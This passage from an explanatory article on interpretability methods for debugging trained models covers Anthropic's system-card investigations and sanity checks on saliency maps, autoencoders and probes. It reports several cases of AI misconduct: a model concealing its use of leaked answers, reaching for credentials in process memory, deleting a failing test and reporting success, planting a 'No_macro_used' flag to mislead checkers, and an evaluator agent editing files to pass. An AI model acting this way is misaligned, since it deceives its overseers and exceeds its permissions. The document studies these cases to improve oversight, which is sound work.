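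An intervention could show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, without moving the coin. The developer could take an ordinary training level, delete the coin feature from the agent's activations, and check whether the agent still runs to the end. If it does, the coin probably isn't why it goes there. Erasing the coin from the screen would test nearly the same thing without access to the network, but either way the developer must first think of removing the coin.

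## What has looking inside shown about language models trained this way?

Moving one coin is enough to expose the shortcut in CoinRun, but a language model trains on far too many tasks for anyone to test every shortcut that way. A strange behaviour in the finished model could also have started in any of three training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. Developers call the last two stages post-training. Features are easier to interpret in a language model than in a game-playing agent because the model reads and writes words, so researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

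Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It describes several investigations of odd behaviour during training or testing. Outsiders can't repeat these investigations because the model's weights aren't public. Anthropic also chose which ones to describe, so they show what the methods can find but not how often the methods succeed.

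### Features, graphs and written explanations

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, using one checkpoint from post-training. The autoencoder worked about as well on other checkpoints, so researchers could follow the same features through post-training.

An **attribution graph** traces the chain of features that led to one word in the output. Each arrow has an estimate, calculated from gradients, of how much one feature raised or lowered another feature or the score of a possible next word. Researchers start from the word the model wrote and follow the strongest arrows back.

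Researchers can also use the scores to compare two possible answers, because the ratio of the answers' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose one chain of features adds 3 to the score for "491" and another adds 2 to the score for "492". If the scores are otherwise equal, the model is e^(3−2), or about 2.7, times as likely to write 491 as 492. Each graph covers one output on one prompt, and its arrows are approximations.

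An **activation oracle** is a copy of the language model trained to take the activations at a single token and describe them in ordinary sentences. In one example, the model had read the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The oracle's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, although the word hadn't appeared yet. The researcher doesn't need a list of features or a question, but the oracle is itself a language model, and its descriptions can be false.

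*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trains this tool, which it now calls an activation verbaliser. A second model receives only the written description, z, and produces a reconstruction, AR(z), of the original activations, h. Training reduces the error ‖h − AR(z)‖². The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

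To measure success, the team divides the average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracts the result from 1. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carry much of the information in the activations. But the training doesn't reward a description for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens more than single details.

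### Working out 24 and writing 48

During training, Opus 4.6 showed a behaviour that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one maths problem, it had to find the area S of a triangle. It correctly reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it kept writing 48. It repeatedly noticed and corrected the mistake, then wrote 48 again, and at one point suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it wrote that S = 24 but gave the area as 48.

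The attribution graph traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. When an activation oracle was applied to a token in the problem, its output described a classic geometry question and added that "the standard answer is 48". The model had apparently memorised an answer to this problem, which competed with the answer it worked out. A developer who saw only the transcript could have suspected the sampler, the program that draws the tokens, because a mismatch between sampler and trainer can also produce tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. A sampling error is an unlikely explanation here because the network itself was favouring 48.

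The model's internals could not show where the memorised answer came from. The model might have read a mistaken solution on a web page during pretraining, and the graph would probably have looked the same. The training records showed that the answer label for this problem was wrong, so the model had earned more reward for 48 than for 24. The wrong label is a setup fault, and it seems to have produced the learned representation, which is the memorised answer. If a program had attached another problem's label to this one, the origin would be a code error, and the graph would still look the same.

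Anthropic doesn't specify the training algorithm, but GRPO illustrates how a wrong label like this can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, all with correct working, but two accidentally end in 48 instead of 24. With 48 as the label, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so before any rescaling, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each right answer has −0.25, and each update makes 48 more likely. Thousands of correctly labelled problems still reward correct working, which probably explains why the model could still calculate 24.

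More generally, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a careful derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). In the triangle problem, the checker gave a higher score to an answer that the model's own working contradicted.

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but it doesn't describe correcting a label and training again, which would directly test whether the wrong labels caused it. A simpler check could also have found this label. The transcript contains both the worked result and the final answer, so a program that compared them would have marked the problem for review. The graph helped explain why they differed.

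Later evidence weakened the link between thrashing and wrong labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model described in April, reports thrashing on other things too, such as variable names in code. These had no answer label that could be wrong, so Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. That still fits the earlier finding from the internals that the model had memorised something. Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty answer. Thrashing is therefore a good reason to check a label, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

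Emotion features would be a poor way to search for bad labels. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long chains of reasoning that showed no sign of trouble. Anthropic estimated that it was active for genuine reasons in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes.

### A tool returned 492 and the model reported 491

In a test before release, Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but Anthropic had rigged the tool to return 492. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

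The researchers first found features related to bugs and deception, so they asked whether the model was lying on purpose. An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. Two chains of features influenced the reply. One started from the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. The other, which had more effect, started from the original question, where the model had already worked out the answer and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The first chain shows that the tool's output reached the model, which makes one kind of code error unlikely.

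The deception features became active later, on the tokens after the model had written 491. An activation oracle applied to the next token described an assistant trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". The written explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined first mentioned deception at the misreported number. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy after creating it, without planning to deceive anyone.

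Anthropic also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This adds little, because both numbers are in the conversation and any careful reader could have asked the same question.

A developer who looked only at the list of active features might have trained the model not to lie. The graph suggests a different remedy, such as practice on tasks where a tool's result conflicts with what the model expects. But the graph explains only how 491 got into the reply. The model also failed to correct the false report afterward, even while its activations represented the report as misleading. Neither finding shows what in training taught the model to behave this way.

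The order in which features became active also helped distinguish an accident from a cover-up in Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid looking suspicious.

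The model's written reasoning revealed the cover-up, so examining its internals wasn't necessary for that. The features mainly support the view that the search itself was an accident. This evidence is weaker because the autoencoder's dictionary may lack a feature for what the model was doing.

### English questions, Russian answers

Early snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a message written entirely in English. One message came from a user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. It still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In the original message, a feature for Russia was active at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. At the word "sitting", an activation oracle described broken English that was probably a translation from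 Russian.

Anthropic examined five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model started writing it. The descriptions rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so these mentions weren't random.

The February system card described this pattern without explaining it. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a likely cause. The model seemed fixed on the user's "real" native language before it had any reasonable clue, so they suspected that someone had translated prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would get a lower loss by detecting slight traces of translation and guessing the original language. They searched the data and found examples that matched this description.

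Of the investigations described here, this one comes closest to tracing a behaviour from the network back to its origin. The internal evidence suggested a cause specific enough to check in the data. It also suggested that the reward was not at fault, because the suspect examples came from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who assumed reinforcement learning was responsible could have spent weeks adjusting rewards.

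Anthropic's summary for general readers says that the examples caused the behaviour, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The paper says only that they corroborated the hypothesis. Removing the examples and repeating the training would show whether they did cause it. A simple program that searched for English prompts with answers in another language could also have found the examples, once someone thought of running it.

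### Screening training transcripts by feature

Each of these investigations began with behaviour that someone had noticed. During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used features to search for problems that nobody had reported. It wrote a list of concepts, such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and generated pairs of texts that differed in one concept. The features that best separated each pair became the ones to monitor. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the method on a larger scale:

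1. Take a sample of post-training transcripts at regular intervals.
2. Record the highest activation of each monitored feature in each transcript.
3. Flag the transcript if that activation is in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. Have people read the most worrying groups.

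The third step flags about 1% of transcripts for each feature even when nothing is wrong. In 100,000 transcripts that resemble the reference set, it would flag about 1,000 per feature. The number flagged is therefore a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves, and the result depends on the sorting and reading that follow. In Opus 4.6, one class of features for awareness of testing was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts.

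Some of those transcripts came from an exercise meant to teach the model to resist flattery. The developers had prewritten many turns of an increasingly emotional conversation, and the model wrote that someone might be testing it. This may be a setup fault, because a model that recognises an exercise may learn to behave well only in exercises. Other transcripts showed that some tasks were impossible or broken. The table lists these cases with similar ones from Mythos Preview. Its last two rows come from a separate study of directions in the activations that correspond to emotions.

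| Model | Task | What was wrong | Active feature or direction | What the model wrote or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Use a database | The database was empty | Being tested | Wondered whether this was a test |
| Opus 4.6 | Prove a theorem | The model judged it false | Being tested | Noted cases where it fails |
| Mythos Preview | Change code and delete files | A bug had left out the deletion tool | Guilt and shame | Emptied the files instead |
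| Mythos Preview | Answer a simple question using a command line | The tool returned nothing | Frustration, then desperation | Tried 847 times and called one attempt a "desperate hack" |
| Mythos Preview | Prove an inequality | It was unprovable as stated | Desperation | Wrote that it was stuck |

In most of these cases the problem is visible in the transcript, and searching for phrases such as "I'm stuck" or counting failed commands would probably have found it. Anthropic notes that when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, it usually said so.

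The most interesting case for debugging is the missing deletion tool, a code error in the training task. The reward would probably not have revealed it, because emptying the files counted as a valid solution. The guilt feature gave the researchers a reason to read that transcript, but the feature responded to the model's workaround, so identifying the missing tool required checking the task itself. Anthropic worried that rewarding a workaround that the model's activations represented as wrong could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

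Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but it never used feature activations as a training signal. If developers rewarded the model for keeping the guilt feature's activation low, training might change how the network represents guilt without changing the behaviour, and the monitor would then stop working.

### When more and less of a feature have the same effect

A feature that is active during bad behaviour may be causing it, restraining it or just responding to it. Anthropic tested which of these was true in an episode where Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the system for access tokens, then tried to read them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at intervals and peaked when the model suggested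 reading that memory.

The researchers then restarted the episode many times while adding this feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. Both changes made the model search for credentials less often. Weakening the feature led the model to try to finish the job by ordinary means, while strengthening it made the model more often stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and the fact that it is bad, so weak activation can bring the idea up and strong activation can trigger a refusal. A developer who tested only one direction would have mistaken the feature for a safeguard (if they strengthened it) or for the cause of the search (if they weakened it).

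The researchers also cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from there. Unexpectedly, strengthening the emotional directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Strengthening directions for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. In unaltered sessions, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activation of the positive emotions, which makes it less likely that the result was a side effect of the intervention. These experiments used an earlier version of the model in which destructive actions were more common.

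### Writing for the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to satisfy whatever checks its work. In one training task, Anthropic told Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True", which had no function, at the top of its script. Although the model had written nothing about a grader, the activation verbaliser's output described the line as a signal to potential checkers and a trick to hide what the code did.

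In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explanations for about 10% of the tokens referred to grading, and these included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The instructions had mentioned a reward, so it isn't surprising that the model represented one.

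The sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules in the second case but none for graders. Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to include one, and didn't test whether the reasoning about graders affected what the model did. For debugging, the explanations are most useful as a reason to inspect the checker. If the checker searches the script for a statement about macros, the reward is at fault. If it doesn't, the model may have learned the habit elsewhere.

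In a causal test on a toy problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the written explanation of the model's activations at the end of the formula. They converted both versions of the explanation back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect.

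This is fairly good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Later models showed the same tendency. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that awareness of graders increased during training, differed between groups of coding tasks and was lower in ordinary use. Weakening this awareness in the activations changed how the model communicated while coding, which suggests that it affects at least the style of the output. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as one of the most capable tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. If models can keep a motive out of their written reasoning, evidence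 from activations becomes more valuable.

The compute required limits how widely developers can use the written explanations. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to explain in full, and say that the tool can't cover every token of a training run. Sparse autoencoders need much less compute, so they are better suited to screening.

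### Comparing snapshots of one model

If a behaviour appears partway through post-training, comparing the model's features before and after might show what changed. Anthropic examined the features whose activation changed most between several snapshots of Opus 4.6. Many of the changes matched the purpose of the training. For example, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tasks that test honesty, and features for scepticism about the supernatural became more active in conversations that test whether the model agrees with unsupported claims.

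Features for artificial intelligence in science fiction also became less active on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, so the model may have come to associate those scenarios less with fiction. When Anthropic made the same comparison for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that features for awareness of being evaluated had become much more active. If a model increasingly recognises such scenarios as tests, good scores on them are less reassuring.

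Unintended changes are harder to interpret. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a wide range of Opus 4.6's test transcripts, and the card gives no cause. In a separate audit, Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the first compares snapshots and the second compares models. But a rise in a feature's activity isn't enough to predict what users will see.

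Anthropic tried to explain changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour through changes in its features, and mostly failed. The researchers collected transcripts that ended in misconduct, cut them off just before it, and let both the pretrained model and the finished one continue. The finished model cheated on tasks and did more than the user had asked more often, but it was deceptive or destructive somewhat less often. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained model has no settled way of behaving in such sessions, and the earlier part of a transcript may already hint at misconduct.

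The researchers couldn't attribute these shifts to particular features. The effect of strengthening a feature often changed during post-training, so strengthening it might promote cheating in one snapshot but not in the next. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activation had changed and how much it affected behaviour.

The researchers also used a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct. In some cases, they found examples that had specifically reinforced that behavior. Anthropic concluded that these examples may explain at least some of the changes more easily than any general mechanism inside the network.

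## When do explanations from the inside mislead?

When Anthropic's researchers first looked into the misreported 491, the features they found suggested a deliberate lie, but an attribution graph later indicated an accident. Mistakes like this are easy to make because a heat map or a named feature usually looks plausible. Several teams have therefore tested explanations in cases where they could determine the right answer, by changing the game, scrambling the network's weights or planting a bug.

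### Testing stories about Atari agents

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel, which seems to confirm that the agent aims for it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked whether explanations like this are correct.

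Atrey and colleagues began with 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps for reinforcement learning, and found 46 claims in 11 of them that used a map as evidence about an Atari agent. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, while the rest only described where the map was bright. Three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues couldn't see what result would count against that claim.

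"Exploratory Not Explanatory" suggests splitting each claim about a saliency map into what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what it does as a result. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore steers the ball there. If that is right, the bright region of the saliency map should move when the tunnel does. The paper tests such predictions with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The altered screens still come from the game's own drawing code, whereas blurring part of a screen produces an image that the game would never show.

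The region around the tunnel became brighter when researchers slid the bricks one way and dimmer when they slid them the other way. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the paddle and ball to the far left, but the brightness still didn't follow the tunnel. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, which doesn't fit a general habit of aiming at tunnels.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the display stayed about as salient as before. The correlations between the change in reward and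 the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one could have been due to chance.

The third test checked an impression, formed by watching Amidar, that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away showed no such effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it harmed the agent's play, but they couldn't show how the agent used it. A score that counts down from 3,000 is also unfamiliar to the agent, which could do some harm by itself. The mistake was to infer what the agent was trying to do from the fact that a region affected its output. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. They chose the three hypotheses themselves and tested one kind of agent, so their results don't show how many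 of the 46 published claims were false.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A more basic worry is that a map may hardly reflect the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this with image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised more than 95% of them but could only guess on new pictures. A method that draws much the same map for a sound network and a scrambled one can't show what the network has learned.

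Two methods failed because their maps barely changed when the weights were random. One was guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the layers. The other combined guided backpropagation with a coarser map called GradCAM. Plain gradients and GradCAM alone passed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those from the methods that failed.

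When several blocks of layers were given random weights, integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun feature analysis, still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original. The outline remains because the method multiplies a gradient by the input. Suppose two pixels have values 0 and 1, and the network's output is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. The gradient is (3, 2), and multiplying it by the input gives (0, 2). With random weights of −1 and −4, the gradient becomes (−1, −4) and the product (0, −4). A map that shows only the size of each value highlights the second pixel both times. The CoinRun researchers kept the signs and then checked their features by editing the network, so they did not rely only on how a map looked.

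Correct maps for two different networks might look alike when the picture shows a single object on a plain background, because there are few other places to highlight. That could explain some of the similarity, but it is a weak defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same after the network had lost everything it had learned.

### Planting bugs in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations reveal known bugs. They planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and tried 15 attribution methods on them. The classifiers were trained on fixed, labelled pictures and did not learn from rewards or generate their own training data, so the results carry over to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

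| Planted bug | What the attribution maps revealed | How people judged the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird on sky, every dog on bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background | Uncertain; some still recommended it |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Little difference between right and wrong labels | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |
| Learned weights accidentally replaced with random ones | Several methods missed changes in the upper layers | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |
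| Pictures of a kind not seen in training | Maps often looked normal | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |

**The background bug** was the clearest success for the explanation methods. The network had learned to rely on the background so thoroughly that it could label empty scenes of sky or bamboo as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's map with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. On their similarity score, identical maps score 1 and a random map scores about 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient target, based on the map for the background alone, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

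Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 on the lenient target, about as well as plain gradients, even though its maps barely depend on a network's upper layers. Some of its agreement with the target may therefore come from the pictures rather than anything the network learned. Testing the same pictures on a network trained on varied backgrounds would show how much.

**Wrong labels** barely changed the heat maps. The researchers compared maps of the same training picture from a network that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This makes sense because a heat map shows which parts of a picture the network used, and a network may use the same parts whether it has learned to call the animal a dog or a bird. An attribution graph revealed more about the wrong answer label in Claude's training because it traced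 which answer the model was favouring.

**Random weights** are the only one of the four that would normally be a code error, such as a program reinitialising part of the network after loading it. The team simulated this in VGG-16, a large pre-trained classifier. Guided backpropagation and several related methods gave nearly the same maps no matter how many upper layers were random, which confirmed the 2018 result.

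Gradient maps from two networks can look similar even when the networks rely on different pixels. Researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and compared its gradient maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The maps had a similarity of 0.70, but when the researchers ranked the pixels by importance, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.001.

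In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. They saw pictures, the model's predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. The model with the background bug got 2, 2 and 3, and the one with wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1. Most people who saw maps from the model with the background bug said the highlighting wasn't where they expected it, but some recommended the model anyway. With the other bugs, people mostly noticed that the predicted breed was wrong and gave little weight to the map.

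Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely on maps more in a task where they can't recognise a wrong answer. This is often true in reinforcement learning, because one odd move in Seaquest is much harder to spot than a poodle labelled as a beagle. But people who can't judge the answer may also be worse at judging the map. Two other tools looked more promising in early tests. One measures the influence of a named concept, and the other ranks training examples by their effect on a prediction, which could make it better suited to finding wrong labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) later called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and deliberately buggy models, because results from existing tests might not transfer to real projects.

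### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders, like heat maps, can mislead, even though their features come from the network's activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model read passages that activated each feature and wrote a description of it. To score the description, a judge used it to decide whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

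In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that received fresh random noise in place of each word scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models also found a clear difference.

A random network can produce readable features because each word always enters it as the same list of numbers, and random layers transform those numbers without erasing them. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to "carrot", which is easy to describe correctly as "active on the word carrot". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across words, using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0,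 and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise.

Heap and colleagues argue that a good average readability score doesn't prove that the features came from learning. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. Game-playing agents may be less prone to this problem, because concepts in board games may not line up with single input symbols as neatly as concepts in language do.

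*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, compared autoencoders trained on a language model with a billion weights to autoencoders trained on a random copy of it. Those trained on the real model did only slightly better on readability, but much better at picking out known facts, such as the topic of a text, and on a test called spurious correlation removal. The result on that test now counts for less, because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that it and a related test in the suite were too unreliable to use. The advantage at picking out known facts still stands, and it shows the value of testing features against labels instead of judging whether they sound sensible.

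*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) poses a harder challenge. It used a trained language model but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 on a test that edits facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. So if a developer can't find an oxygen feature in a Seaquest agent, the network may still have one, especially if oxygen is rarely low in the data.

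Features can also change with the autoencoder's random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a lower rate, with often fewer than half of the features surviving a change of seed.

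Removing the features that recurred in almost every run damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many that almost never recurred. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. If a diagnosis depends on one feature, it is worth training a second autoencoder to see whether the feature recurs.

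### Information the network carries but doesn't use

Probes have a similar problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on a copy of BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

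Some apparent links between a unit's activity and a variable such as the oxygen level are due to chance. If a developer tests 200 units and accepts any result with p below 0.05, about 10 will pass even if none is related to oxygen. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.00025 here, removes most false alarms.

The correction doesn't help when the information is present but the network doesn't use it. Suppose one layer of a Pong agent contains the ball's velocity v and the gap g between ball and paddle, and the next layer calculates the score for "up" as 2g + 0v. A probe can read v perfectly, but changing v never moves the paddle. BERT similarly encoded where phrases begin but didn't need that information to predict words.

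There are several reasons a probe might find a fact that the policy doesn't use. The fact may be easy to recover from the input and pass through the layers. If the network also estimates value, the value function may use the fact when the policy doesn't. Or the probe may be reading something else that usually accompanies the fact. The first reason can account for most of a probe's success. In the *SAEBench* comparison, probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained language model and 84% on the random one, so training accounted for only the last 10 points. Similarly, a probe may be able to read the ball's velocity from an untrained Pong network that receives four frames at once.

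### Removing a part without seeing a change

Deleting a feature can fail to reveal that the network uses it, because a second mechanism may take over. This is probably why the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after its buzzsaw feature was deleted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on language models that calls this the "hydra effect".

A backup unit can hide the cause of a behavior. Let L be 1 when the oxygen is low and 0 otherwise. One unit outputs A = L, and a backup unit outputs B = max(0, L − A), so the backup is active only when the oxygen is low and A is 0. The submarine surfaces if A + B is at least 1. When the oxygen is low in normal play, A is 1 and B is 0, so A makes the submarine surface. If a developer deletes A, B rises to 1 and the submarine surfaces anyway, so the developer might wrongly conclude that A does nothing. Deleting both units would stop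 the submarine from surfacing and reveal the mechanism.

Edits can also mislead in the opposite way. Copying activations from one run to another along a chosen direction sometimes changes the behaviour by switching on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The edit then shows that the direction *can* control the behaviour, but not that it usually does.

### Bugs in the analysis code

Even a well-designed test can give a wrong answer if its code has a bug. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. They built an AI evaluator that reads each report, runs the code and tries to reproduce the results, and three of the researchers did the same checks by hand.

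More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on whether the report, code and conclusions agreed. These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because many failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, which stop a program and so can't produce a false result unnoticed. The scoring was also strict, since one failure in three automated runs counted as a failure.

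The quieter errors matter more for debugging:

- One AI agent measured how well its explanation predicted a model's outputs on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this. It reported a correlation of 0.66, and the full dataset gave 0.72.
- Another wrote that its results strongly supported the mechanism it had proposed, although that mechanism on its own reproduced −4.2% of the model's performance.
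- In a third project, removing the supposedly important parts of the network had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.
- One of the human-written projects lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, so nobody could check those results from the published files.

The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems people had found, plus 51 they had missed. In early runs, though, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. People also caught errors it missed, including a figure that an AI agent had presented as an average over several tasks but had taken from a single one.

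None of these projects was about debugging reinforcement learning, where the analysis and the training program often share code. If both call the same faulty greyscale function, the fish will be missing from the researcher's pictures as well as the agent's. If the analysis prepares screens differently from the training program, a probe may fail even when the network is working correctly. A simple safeguard is to pass some recorded raw screens through the analysis code and check that the network gives the same action probabilities as it did during play. This catches differences between the two programs but not mistakes they share, which the researcher can find by looking at the raw screens.

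### Controls for a diagnosis

Repeating the analysis on an **untrained network** shows how much of a result comes from the input and the analysis method. The developer keeps the architecture, randomises the weights and redoes every step, including choosing the layer and naming the features. One random network isn't enough, because random networks differ. If a probe does better on the trained agent than on each of 19 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. Heap and colleagues found that random weights gave results closer to the trained model's when they matched the average size and spread of its weights than when they were its original starting weights. Matched weights therefore make the comparison tougher.

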